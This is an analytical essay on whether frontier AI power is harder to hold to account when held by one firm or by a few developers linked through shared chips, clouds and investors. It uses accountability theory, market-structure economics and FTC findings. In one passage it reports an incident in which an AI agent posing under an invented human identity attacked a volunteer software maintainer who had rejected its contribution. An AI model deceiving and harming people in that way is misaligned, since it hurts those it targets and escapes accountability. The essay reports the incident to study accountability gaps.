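# AI power held by a few linked organisations or by a single firm: which is harder to hold to account

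## What is being compared, and what accountability requires

Training the most capable AI models costs so much that only a handful of companies do it, and those companies share many of their suppliers, investors and public customers. Would the public be safer with one dominant company, or with five that buy from the same chipmaker, run their models in the same few clouds, take money from overlapping investors and sell to the same ministries? Some people think five would be worse because nobody has to answer for the group as a whole when something goes wrong, while others think one would be worse because nothing outside it would be strong enough to stop it.

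A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of the day. *Compute* is the processing power needed to train and run those models, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses a developer's model in its own products or decisions, such as a bank that uses one to screen loan applications. Many developers keep a model's parameters (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) on machines they control and sell access to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) credit such models with countering the concentration of AI in a few rich firms. They also concede that copies can spread "beyond any central point that can take accountability", and that no developer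 can recall them. This concession is somewhat more credible because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open models itself.

### Power and its concentration

The usual definition of power comes from the sociologist Max Weber (1922), who described it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He distinguished power from authority, which exists where people can be expected to obey a command because it is a command. In his example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has authority only if its managers can also give the other banks orders and expect obedience.

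A chipmaker that decides which developers receive chips first has power over those developers in Weber's sense, but it cannot order them to withdraw a dangerous model. Someone inside a single company can give that order, so a regulator who wants conduct to change has an obvious person to press. With linked organisations, the regulator may have to press several people.

*Concentration* is the gathering of power in few hands, and it comes in degrees. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes the extreme case, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The world is a long way from that, since no company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to the same page. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a looser description, the concentration of power and resources "within certain entities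 or groups". One anonymous respondent pictured the three largest AI corporations amassing data and selling it to a government, which then uses it for surveillance. To the people under surveillance, power would still seem concentrated, even though no company dominates the other two or carries out the surveillance itself.

Three arrangements need comparing:

- **Single firm:** one company holds the leading AI capability and has no near rival.
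- **Linked group:** a few developers share suppliers, investors and public customers, and none controls the whole.
- **Independent rivals:** many developers compete without such ties.

The independent rivals are mostly there as a control. A complaint about the linked group may really be a complaint about how few members it has, or it may be about the ties among them, and a case with many members and no ties at least shows what the group lacks. (Separating the two effects properly would take a fourth case, a few developers with no ties.)

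"Distributed power", the usual phrase for the linked group, means that several organisations hold the power and none controls the whole, not that everyone has a share. If each company had a dozen directors, sixty people would make the main decisions in a group of five companies, compared with twelve in a single firm. Both numbers are tiny in a world of eight billion people, but the difference between them may greatly affect whether anyone can check that power.

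An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, helps explain why. It attributes society's restraining force to many people with broadly similar power who influence and depend on one another. In a linked group, the five companies may depend on one another in this way, but that mutual dependence need not extend to everyone else. A second supplier does not by itself give the public much leverage either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), which deals with human rights in the European Union, argues that power does most damage where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or obtain a review. On that view, people must be able to contest a decision in practice, and having another product on the market does not guarantee that they can.

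### The steps of accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) gives the standard account. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, which is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, voters or customers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

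Suppose a benefits office screens claims with a tool that a software company built on a frontier developer's model, and the tool wrongly refuses several thousand people. What has to happen before anyone is accountable?

**Accountability requires an identifiable actor.** Bovens assumes one in his definition, but he also discusses at length how hard it can be to find. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who included "assigning causality and responsibility" in accountability. In the benefits case, the actor could be the office, the software company, the developer or perhaps the cloud provider. Scholars call this difficulty the problem of many hands. Bovens describes one way around it, corporate accountability, in which the forum treats the organisation as a single actor and leaves aside which employee did what. This works for a company because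 a company is a legal person. A linked group usually isn't, so a court can't summon it as a single actor.

**The actor must be obliged to explain itself to someone in particular.** Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, because it gives forums information but need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. A developer that publishes a long safety report for the general public has been transparent, but it has been accountable only if somebody can question it about the report. Bovens does not require the obligation to come from statute, and allows it to be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits.

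**The forum must be able to test the explanation and judge the conduct against some standard.** In the benefits office example, it needs someone who can tell a careless design from an unforeseeable error. Much of the relevant expertise is presumably inside AI companies, which gives competitors an unusual public value as sources of comparison.

**Accountability requires possible consequences.** Bovens argues that being held to account differs from volunteering information because the forum could impose sanctions, even if it never does. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because an ombudsman who cannot punish can still be very effective in securing redress. For an AI company, the consequences might include a fine, damages, a lost contract or a ban on a product. The benefits office cannot credibly threaten to cancel its contract if it cannot function without the system.

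Bovens was writing about European public bodies, which owe explanations because they exercise public authority. A private company owes them only where law, contract or public pressure creates the obligation, and voters can hold it to account only through their governments. Even so, it is now common to apply his definition of accountability to AI, which seems harmless as long as the forum is named each time.

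Bovens treats the existence of an accountability relationship as a yes-or-no matter, and its adequacy as a matter of degree. The question of which is harder to hold to account is mostly about degree, since both the single firm and the members of the linked group already face courts and customers. Bovens also insists that actors are held to account after the fact. Accountability can still prevent harm, because an actor that expects a bad verdict may change course beforehand, but only while it believes that the forum will still be able to hurt it later.

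### Two opposing theses

The case that the linked group is worse rests on four premises:

1. Frontier models cost so much that only a few developers can train them.
2. Those few depend on shared suppliers and investors, and public institutions come to depend on their systems.
3. The steps of accountability fail more often in such a group than they would with a single firm.
4. The harm that the group could do is no smaller.

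The claims about cost and ties concern the market, and there is evidence to examine. For instance, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) reports that three cloud companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Most of the argument, though, is about whether linked organisations are harder to hold to account than a single firm. The reasoning is that each member can truthfully point to another, so nobody accounts for the outcome. The developer says the deployer misused the model, the deployer says it relied on the developer's tests, and the ministry says it followed procurement rules.

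Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, give the most developed version of this worry for AI. They warn of accountability spread across so many actors "that none is answerable". They go further than most by arguing that, in some configurations, no amount of effort within the existing set-up will produce accountability. They worked from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied the result to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent using an invented human identity attacked a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody could identify the person operating the agent, so there was no identifiable actor to hold to account.

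It is much weaker evidence about market structure. Nguyen and colleagues studied how AI systems are built and deployed, not whether five linked companies leave more gaps than one. A dominant firm would also buy chips, rent data centres and sell to deployers, unless it owned the whole chain. In the benefits case, the office, software company and developer could blame one another just as easily if the world had one developer instead of five. Supporting the thesis requires evidence of failures that come from having *several* developers, or from the ties among them, and not just evidence that AI supply chains are confusing.

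The opposing thesis is that a single firm would be harder to hold to account because it would lack rivals. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one centralised effort to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) with several competing ones. It argues that merging them would leave fewer actors with the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and would remove the pressure to compete on safety. The project's designers could write in checks and balances, but a powerful project could abandon these policies more easily than competing firms could ignore threats to their survival. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that even the wisest supreme leader is "a single point of failure", and that the prospect of so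 much power invites corruption and struggles to seize it.

The argument that a single firm is harder to hold to account runs roughly as follows. Judging a frontier developer takes expertise, and rivals are a major source of it. Punishing one takes an alternative, because a government will hesitate to cut off its only supplier. A firm with a large enough lead might eventually stop depending on courts, governments or customers at all. Failure at that point could be permanent, whereas a legislature can later fix confusion among several companies.

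Forethought calls its piece a rough research note, finds it "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, and only guesses that it would be bad on balance. The single project it considers is closely integrated with the US government, unlike a private company that has outrun its competitors. Most importantly for this comparison, the advantage it sees in having several projects comes from their being independent centres of power. If shared investors and suppliers make rivals reluctant to expose one another, a linked group loses some of that advantage. How much it loses is an empirical question, and probably the main one that decides between the two theses.

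Both sides can accept Bovens's steps, but they mostly disagree about which step fails. With a linked group, the difficulty starts with identifying the responsible actor. With a single firm, everyone knows who the actor is, but it is unclear whether anyone can impose consequences on it.

### How much harm, and how easily corrected

Arguments about AI power often confuse how much harm a holder of power could do with how readily others could correct its behaviour. A company capable of enormous damage might still obey a court order the same day, while modest damage by a loose group might continue for twenty years because nobody can establish which member is responsible for stopping it.

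Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration separates the harm, which is disempowerment, from the failure to correct it, which is entrenchment. AI must enable "a single actor or small group of actors" to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition covers both a single company and a group of five, so it does not settle which is worse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly require anyone who predicts catastrophe to explain separately the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way back, and they do not count evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

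How much harm misconduct does each year matters separately from how long it takes to correct. Suppose a single firm's misconduct does 10 units of harm a year and a court ends it after two years, for a total of 20. A linked group's misconduct does only 6 units a year, but it takes five years to work out who must change what, for a total of 30. The group does more harm overall, despite doing less each year. The thesis therefore doesn't strictly need the premise that the group's possible harm is no smaller than the single firm's, because slower correction can be enough to make the group worse.

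If the single firm has a 2% chance of never being corrected, and we count a century of harm in that case, its expected total rises to 39.6 (98% of 20, plus 2% of 1,000), which makes it worse than the linked group. If the linked group has the same 2% chance, its total becomes 41.4 and it is again the worse of the two. Nobody knows the real figures, but on assumptions like these the answer depends heavily on the small chance that correction fails for good, and on whether that chance is lower when several companies hold the power.

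## Why the cost of frontier AI leaves room for only a few developers

The case against the linked group starts from the premise that frontier models cost so much that only a few developers can train them. But the same cost could reduce those few to one, leaving no linked group to worry about. Comparing the two arrangements is therefore only worthwhile if high costs can hold the number of developers at a few for a long time.

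### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Training a model is mostly a *fixed cost*, which the developer pays once, however many people use the result. Answering a request has a *cost per use*, mainly for computing time and electricity. As an invented example, suppose training costs $1 billion and each request costs one cent to serve. A developer that serves a billion requests spends an average of $1.01 on each, while one that serves 100 billion spends two cents. Economists call this fall in average cost an *economy of scale*.

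Having a single developer would always cost least, because a second one has to pay for a second training run. More than one may still survive, because firms usually charge more than their cost per use, and the difference may be enough to pay for several developers' training runs. A model that goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot gives the number that can survive. In it, each firm decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where buyers take the total. The model suits an industry that has to build data centres before it can sell much, although AI companies also set prices directly.

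Suppose buyers demand S(a − P) units at price P, where S is the size of the market and a is the price at which nobody buys. Each firm pays c per unit and a fixed cost of F. A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin on it, P − c, but lowers the price by 1/S on each of the q units it was already selling. It expands until the gain, P − c, equals the loss, q/S, so each firm sells q = S(P − c).

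With n equal firms, total sales are nS(P − c), which must match the S(a − P) that buyers demand. Solving for the margin gives P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1). Each firm sells S(a − c)/(n + 1) units at that margin, so its profit is:

S(a − c)²/(n + 1)² − F

New firms enter until one more would make everyone lose money. With a − c = 10, the results are:

| Market size (S) | Fixed cost (F) | Number of firms | Margin per unit | Units each firm sells |
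|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In the small market, each of the four firms sells two units at a margin of 2, which earns exactly the 4 it needs to cover its fixed cost. A fifth firm would cut each firm's earnings to about 2.8. When the market quadruples and the fixed cost stays the same, the number of firms rises only to nine, because every new firm lowers the margin. When the fixed cost quadruples as well, the number drops back to four. The number of firms depends on the ratio of market size to fixed cost, so knowing that a market is booming helps little in predicting how many developers it will hold unless we also know how the cost of training changes.

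### Why training costs grow with the market

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why something like the fixed cost of 16 in the larger market should arise in certain industries. A *sunk cost* is one that a firm can't get back if it leaves the industry. Some sunk costs come with the technology, such as the price of the smallest workable factory. Others are *endogenous*, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, as they do with advertising or research.

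One of the nine firms that each spend 4 and just break even considers spending more up front to make a better product. The improvement costs the same however many people buy it, but in a market four times as large it can win roughly four times as many extra sales. Spending that would have lost money in the small market is now profitable. Rivals have to match it or lose customers, and some leave because they can't afford to. Buyers end up with better products from about as many firms as before.

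The return to exactly four firms comes from the numbers in the example. Sutton's result is only that where firms compete like this, the largest firms' share of the market cannot fall below some minimum, however big the market gets. He tested it on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. Concentration could fall very low in a large market where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but it did not where they advertised heavily. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though advertising food is very different from training AI models.

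The theory applies to AI if developers can improve their models mainly by spending more up front, and if most buyers will pay for the better model. There is decent support for the first condition. Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025) summarises a November 2024 talk in which the economist Anton Korinek said that the effective computing power used in training was growing tenfold a year. ("Effective" power usually counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so spending need not have grown that fast.) He attributed the investment in computing power to *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with computing power. This predictability presumably makes the escalation in spending worse, because a company that knows roughly what the next billion dollars will buy can raise the money more easily.

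Korinek also mentioned developments that could change this situation. Developers might run short of training data, and further progress could then come from AI-generated data, more efficient algorithms, or computing done outside training. If a model improves by using more computing on each answer, some of the cost moves from F to c, and customers pay for it as they use the model. That should help smaller developers. More efficient algorithms help them less than one might expect, because a rich developer that can train last year's model for half the price has a strong incentive to spend the savings on a better one.

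The cost of training also affects who can examine the result. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that research groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. Courts and regulators then depend more on rival developers for expertise, so the number of developers affects oversight as well as prices.

### What economists expect of AI

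The main economic analysis of the industry's structure is *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Korinek and Jai Vipra, a researcher at Cornell University. They find large economies of scale and economies of *scope*, which arise when one product serves many purposes and so spreads its cost further. They think these may push the market towards greater concentration. They are also concerned about *tipping*, in which an early advantage helps a firm gain further advantages until it has most of the market. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, concludes more strongly that the market for the most advanced models may become extremely concentrated because of the cost of computing power and data.

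A market tips only if being ahead helps a firm stay ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a plausible way for this to happen, in which access to compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. A company that can finance large projects from its own profits, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, has a further advantage. The firms in the Cournot example would then no longer be equal, because the leader could pay F from past earnings while the others would have to raise it from investors.

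Investors were quite willing to fund frontier AI in 2024. According to Korinek and Vipra, an estimate put the entire market for generative AI at just $3 billion in 2023, whereas Microsoft alone had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion by November 2024. OpenAI had raised another $6.6 billion in October, at a valuation of $157 billion. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the investment covers several years and the market estimate only one, but sales of that size could not have paid for the training runs. Investors paid for them because they expected a much larger market later.

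Forecasters disagree about how large the market for AI will become. Korinek and Vipra cite investment banks and consultancies that expected AI to underpin 7% to 10% of world output within a decade, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth. They say that if Acemoglu is right, the concentration of the AI market will be "a footnote in economic history". At the other extreme, if AI could do any cognitive work, the market for models would become the whole economy, and whoever controlled those models would gain unprecedented power. By Sutton's reasoning, even a market that size might support only a few developers, because their spending would rise in proportion to it.

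Korinek and Vipra describe the market of late 2024 as close to *Bertrand competition*, in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely exceeds the cost per use. They rightly take this as a sign of fierce competition, but if the price falls all the way to c, no firm earns anything towards its training costs, and the four firms in the Cournot example can't survive. Pure Bertrand competition with identical products leaves room for only one firm, because a second would eliminate the margin that either needs to cover those costs. Differences between products can relieve this pressure, as can tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices up without any agreement. The market can therefore hold more developers when they compete less fiercely.

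Low prices in 2024 are therefore ambiguous evidence. They show that no developer could charge what it liked, but also that several depended on investors' money, which could run out. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns of an AI bust like those of the railroads, in which dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the Cournot example, the market also becomes more concentrated, to a rather extreme degree. If the market shrinks from 4 back to 1 while a competitive training run still costs 16, two firms would each earn about 11 before fixed costs and a single firm would earn 25, so only one could pay for the next run. The others could keep selling the models they have already trained, perhaps for years, but they would stop developing frontier models.

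Some developers don't need AI to pay for itself. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta could give away its Llama models without undercutting its revenue, because its main business was advertising. OpenAI's structure at the time suggested that it had aims other than profit. With companies like these, the market can hold more developers than could recover their costs from AI, at least until those companies lose interest.

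In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two extremes. Competition might make AI a cheap commodity that everyone can use, or a few firms might dominate and their owners might take most of the returns. Barr relied on Korinek and Vipra for the economies of scale, so his speech shows that their argument has reached policymakers, but it isn't independent evidence for the argument.

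Barr returned to the subject at Yale University on 12 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports him as saying that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad. He also warned that if a few firms came to dominate, their owners' and managers' wealth would surge while smaller businesses lost ground. Infobae's *Un gobernador de la Reserva Federal pidió prepararse para graves trastornos* (2026) stresses that he was not making a prediction. His subject was inequality, and his two scenarios were continued competition among AI companies and dominance by a few of them, not by a single firm.

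At Yale, Barr noted that some people think many businesses could meet most of their AI needs with smaller models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. A company that uses AI to sort invoices may see no benefit in a model that can also prove theorems. If enough buyers are like that, spending more on training wins fewer customers than Sutton's theory assumes, and many lower-cost developers can survive below the frontier. They wouldn't replace the frontier developers for the hardest work, and might not for the most dangerous work.

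The number of model developers is also only one measure of concentration. *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, a post for general readers about a survey by the economist Joshua Gans, distinguishes three markets: the data that developers train models on, the data that a trained model works from, and the predictions it produces. Gans says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the post for him. A hospital group with unique records could have a great deal of power over medical AI even if a dozen developers wanted to buy them. Counting developers would miss this, along with the chip suppliers, clouds and investors that developers share.

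### How long leads have lasted

Between 2023 and 2024, OpenAI's lead shrank and entrants found it easier to catch up, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were tipping towards one firm. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 had a significant technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

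The lead also changed hands. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, and Google DeepMind displaced OpenAI in early August. OpenAI tended to release an update soon after losing first place, and it was back in the lead by November. Its best model then had a 55.3% chance of beating Google DeepMind's on a given request and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. A customer who switched from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's would not often have noticed a difference.

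These percentages probably make the leaders look closer than they were. The original GPT-4 scored 1186 on the same leaderboard, compared with 1340 for OpenAI's best model. By the leaderboard's formula, the newer model would beat the original only about 71% of the time, despite roughly a year and a half of rapid progress. The leading score rose by 154 points between March 2023 and September 2024, or a little under 9 points a month, so the 54 points between first and fourth place amount to about six months of progress. This estimate is crude, since progress was not steady and chat preferences leave out a lot of what models can do, but it describes the gap more usefully than a 57.7% win rate.

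Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 1267, which was 73 points behind OpenAI's best model. The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of a little over eight months for that gap. Several of the 16 developers that had passed the original GPT-4 had also published their models. So less than 20 months after GPT-4 came out, a company with no training budget could run a better model.

Open-weight models limit a frontier developer's ability to raise prices or impose objectionable terms, because its customers have a free alternative that is less than a year behind. But they also shorten the time in which the developer can earn back its training costs. If the lag is eight months, a $1 billion training run has to bring in about $125 million a month above the cost of serving requests before the free version arrives, and a four-month lag doubles that amount. Open-weight models may therefore reduce the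 number of frontier developers that can survive.

Prices fell quickly over the same period. OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months and made its models more than three times as fast. It had strong reason to, because Chinese developers such as Zhipu AI and Qwen ranked close behind the leading American ones.

The best evidence against tipping is probably xAI. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model was in the top three. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the frontier is contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". This is only a narrow check on an established leader, because hardly anyone can spend that much. It is also slow. A government that needed a new company to do what xAI did before it could ban its only supplier's model would wait well over a year.

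This turnover did not extend to customers in the same way. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue after losing most of its technical lead. If revenue pays for the next training run, that advantage could turn back into a technical one. These figures are two years old, and every model in the 2024 ranking is now obsolete. Barr's comment about vigorous competition suggests that the market had not tipped by November 2026, although a remark in a speech is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

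### Whether automated research could make a lead permanent

The past may be a poor guide if AI takes over AI research. In his July speech, Barr said that developers use AI to build better AI, so the company with the best model also has the best tool for making the next one. He named this as a second force for concentration, separate from economies of scale, and said that the leaders' advantage "may prove to be unprecedented", though he gave no figures for the effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has set a target of fully automating AI research by 2028.

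Faster progress does not by itself mean that the leading developer will stay ahead for good. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The leader makes one unit of progress a month for the first six months, two a month for the next six because AI is helping, and four a month for the six after that. Its total after 6, 12 and 18 months is 6, 18 and 42 units, while the follower's is 0, 6 and 18. The gap in capability grows from 6 to 12 to 24 units, but the follower is still six months behind because it gets the same help from AI when it reaches the same point.

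The lead lasts only if something stops the follower from catching up. The leader might win so many customers that nobody will fund its rival's next training run, or it might buy up the chips its rival needs. It might also stop releasing its best models, so that others can no longer learn from them. Each of these is easier with a gap of 24 units instead of 6, and six months might also be long enough for a developer to do things that a court could not reverse. Automated research therefore makes a single firm more likely by giving the leader a larger temporary advantage, which it can use to hold back its rivals.

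Limited compute and copying by rivals would both shorten a leader's lead. Automated researchers need compute to run experiments, so a leader with plenty of ideas might still have to wait for chips. Followers can copy a method once they know it works, which is usually cheaper than discovering it. It's hard to say whether these effects would outweigh the leader's ability to deprive its rivals of resources, because nobody has seen a fully automated developer compete with one that is six months behind.

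The cost of frontier AI therefore supports the first premise of the case against the linked group, but it doesn't support a prediction that only one firm will remain. In the Cournot example, a market that can only just support four firms still has room for two until the fixed cost, relative to the size of the market, is nearly three times as high. Rising training costs can remove the room for a second firm if sales disappoint or investors withdraw, and so can price competition that prevents every developer from recovering the cost of training. If the market grows about as fast as training costs, a few developers can remain for a long time, even if none has a secure lead.

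## How the few developers are tied to one another and to public institutions

Even if the market can support several frontier developers for a long time, they may not be independent of one another. If two of them rely on a cloud company that would lose money when one exposes problems at the other, regulators who want an expert opinion and customers who want to switch have fewer independent options than the number of developers suggests.

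### Chips and clouds

Nvidia designs most of the chips on which frontier models run. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Nvidia announced at the same time that OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems and that Anthropic would run on Nvidia hardware for the first time. Anthropic already used chips designed by Google and Amazon, so adding Nvidia made it less dependent on any one supplier. But the deal also gave the leading developers another supplier in common, so diversification that is sensible for each developer can tie the group more closely together.

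Changing chip designer only partly protects a developer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and it buys the machines that print the finest circuits from a single Dutch company, ASML. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's no longer pays Nvidia's prices, but a blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of both companies' chips.

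Nvidia depends on its customers too. Bajwa and Nellis of Reuters reported from a company filing that four unnamed customers supplied 61% of Nvidia's $57 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2025, up from 56% one quarter earlier. Those four may not be the companies that use the chips, since Nvidia counts direct buyers as its customers (Fortune, 2025). Still, a supplier with so few large buyers can't casually refuse one of them. In Weber's terms, each side has some power over the other, but they will mostly use it to argue about prices and delivery dates. Neither has much reason to use it to help a member of the public harmed by a model.

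The cloud contracts are better documented because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, demanded them. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about three partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found, with many names and details blacked out.

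At least one contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud. Several contracts restricted what a developer could share with other cloud companies. The cloud companies could also learn much from the partnerships. Some had rights to their partner's models and training methods, at least one partnership let engineers work inside the other company, and one cloud company received weekly revenue trends. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for seeing what infrastructure AI would need.

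A cloud company in that position might learn of a developer's misconduct long before a regulator did, and it employs people who would understand it. It also competes with the developer, since each of the three cloud companies builds its own models, as the FTC pointed out when it published the report. But it earns billions from hosting the developer, which gives it a strong reason to keep quiet about misconduct that an ordinary competitor might be tempted to expose.

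The FTC's evidence is limited because the companies' documents run only to September 2024 and the staff say they offer no formal legal or economic analysis. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Her staff more cautiously listed these as effects to watch. Two commissioners disagreed with part of the report (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

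The best-known exclusive arrangement made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019, but a change to their agreement in April 2026 allowed OpenAI to use Amazon's cloud as well, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish report on Microsoft's annual filing. However, OpenAI has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so leaving Microsoft would be very expensive. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, the commitment would take more than ten years to use up.

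### Suppliers that own and finance their customers

According to public reports that FTC staff collected, Microsoft invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and by January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. These investments linked the companies in two separate clusters, one around each developer.

Three of the industry's main suppliers, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, have now invested or agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, assuming all convertible holdings become shares (Game Industry Library, *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026*, 2026), and CentrumXP reports that the stake is worth $135 billion. Microsoft has also made a $5 billion bet on Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, and reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia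 said in late 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and up to $10 billion in Anthropic. When OpenAI announced a funding round in February 2026, Nvidia's part was $30 billion. Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, agreed to put up to $50 billion into the same round.

Much of the money a supplier invests in a developer returns to the supplier, which FTC staff call *circular spending*. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which promises to spend $8 billion of it on that company's cloud. If the service costs $5 billion to provide, the cloud company has spent a net $7 billion (10 − 8 + 5) on a stake priced at $10 billion, and it also reports $8 billion of sales. If the developer fails, the cloud company still has the data centres. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that it could resell the capacity or use it itself. In a variant of this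 arrangement, Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies and then rents some of the chips back. Bajwa and Nellis report that its commitments to do so doubled in one quarter to $26 billion.

The developer does need the computing, so none of this is a sham. But circular spending makes it harder to tell how much outside demand there is, and it gives suppliers a stake in how the developer fares in court. If a court order cut OpenAI's value by a fifth, Microsoft's holding would fall by about $27 billion at the reported valuation, before counting any lost cloud sales. Microsoft would then have a direct reason to oppose the order, and it has far more political experience than a young AI company.

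The same stake also gives Microsoft a reason to stop OpenAI from doing anything that might bring on such an order. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on whether Microsoft expects the misconduct to come out. An investor that expects exposure would press for better behaviour, but otherwise it has little to gain from raising the matter.

An investor can also have less influence over a developer than the size of its investment suggests. The FTC staff cite reports that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, though one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for over three years. The supplier is not always the stronger party, either. The Next Web reports a Bloomberg estimate that OpenAI accounts for roughly 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, although Microsoft states in its annual filing that no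 customer provides more than 10% of its total revenue.

### Counting independent firms

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, two score 2 × 50² = 5,000, and a monopolist scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is easier to interpret.

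The ordinary index treats two companies as separate even if the same people own both. Economists therefore devised a version that adjusts for common ownership. It assumes that managers care about their owners' total returns, and gives each firm a weight λ (lambda) for how much it values a dollar of its rival's profit compared with a dollar of its own. For two equal firms with the same λ, the adjusted index is:

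5,000 × (1 + λ)

λ for firm A is a ratio of two sums over A's owners. The numerator is the sum of each owner's share of the control of A multiplied by its share of the profits of B. The denominator is the same sum with A's profits in place of B's. An owner with no stake in B adds nothing to the numerator. If the same owners hold both firms in equal proportion, the two sums are equal, so λ is 1 and the index is 10,000, as if there were one firm.

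Partial overlaps give stranger results. In each row of this table, the two firms have the same ownership pattern, and control is proportional to shares.

| Owners of the two firms | λ | Adjusted index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner in common | 0 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| One investor has 20% of each, and each firm's own founder has the other 80% | 0.06 | 5,294 | 1.9 |
| One investor has 20% of each, and 1,000 small owners, different for each firm, split the rest | 0.98 | 9,921 | 1.0 |
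| The same owners, in equal proportion | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 |

The investor has 20% of each firm in both middle rows, yet the index shows almost two independent firms in one row and barely more than one in the other. The results differ because the formula assumes that a large shareholder gets its way when all the others are tiny. That assumption about boardroom politics may be true, but the index is not evidence for it.

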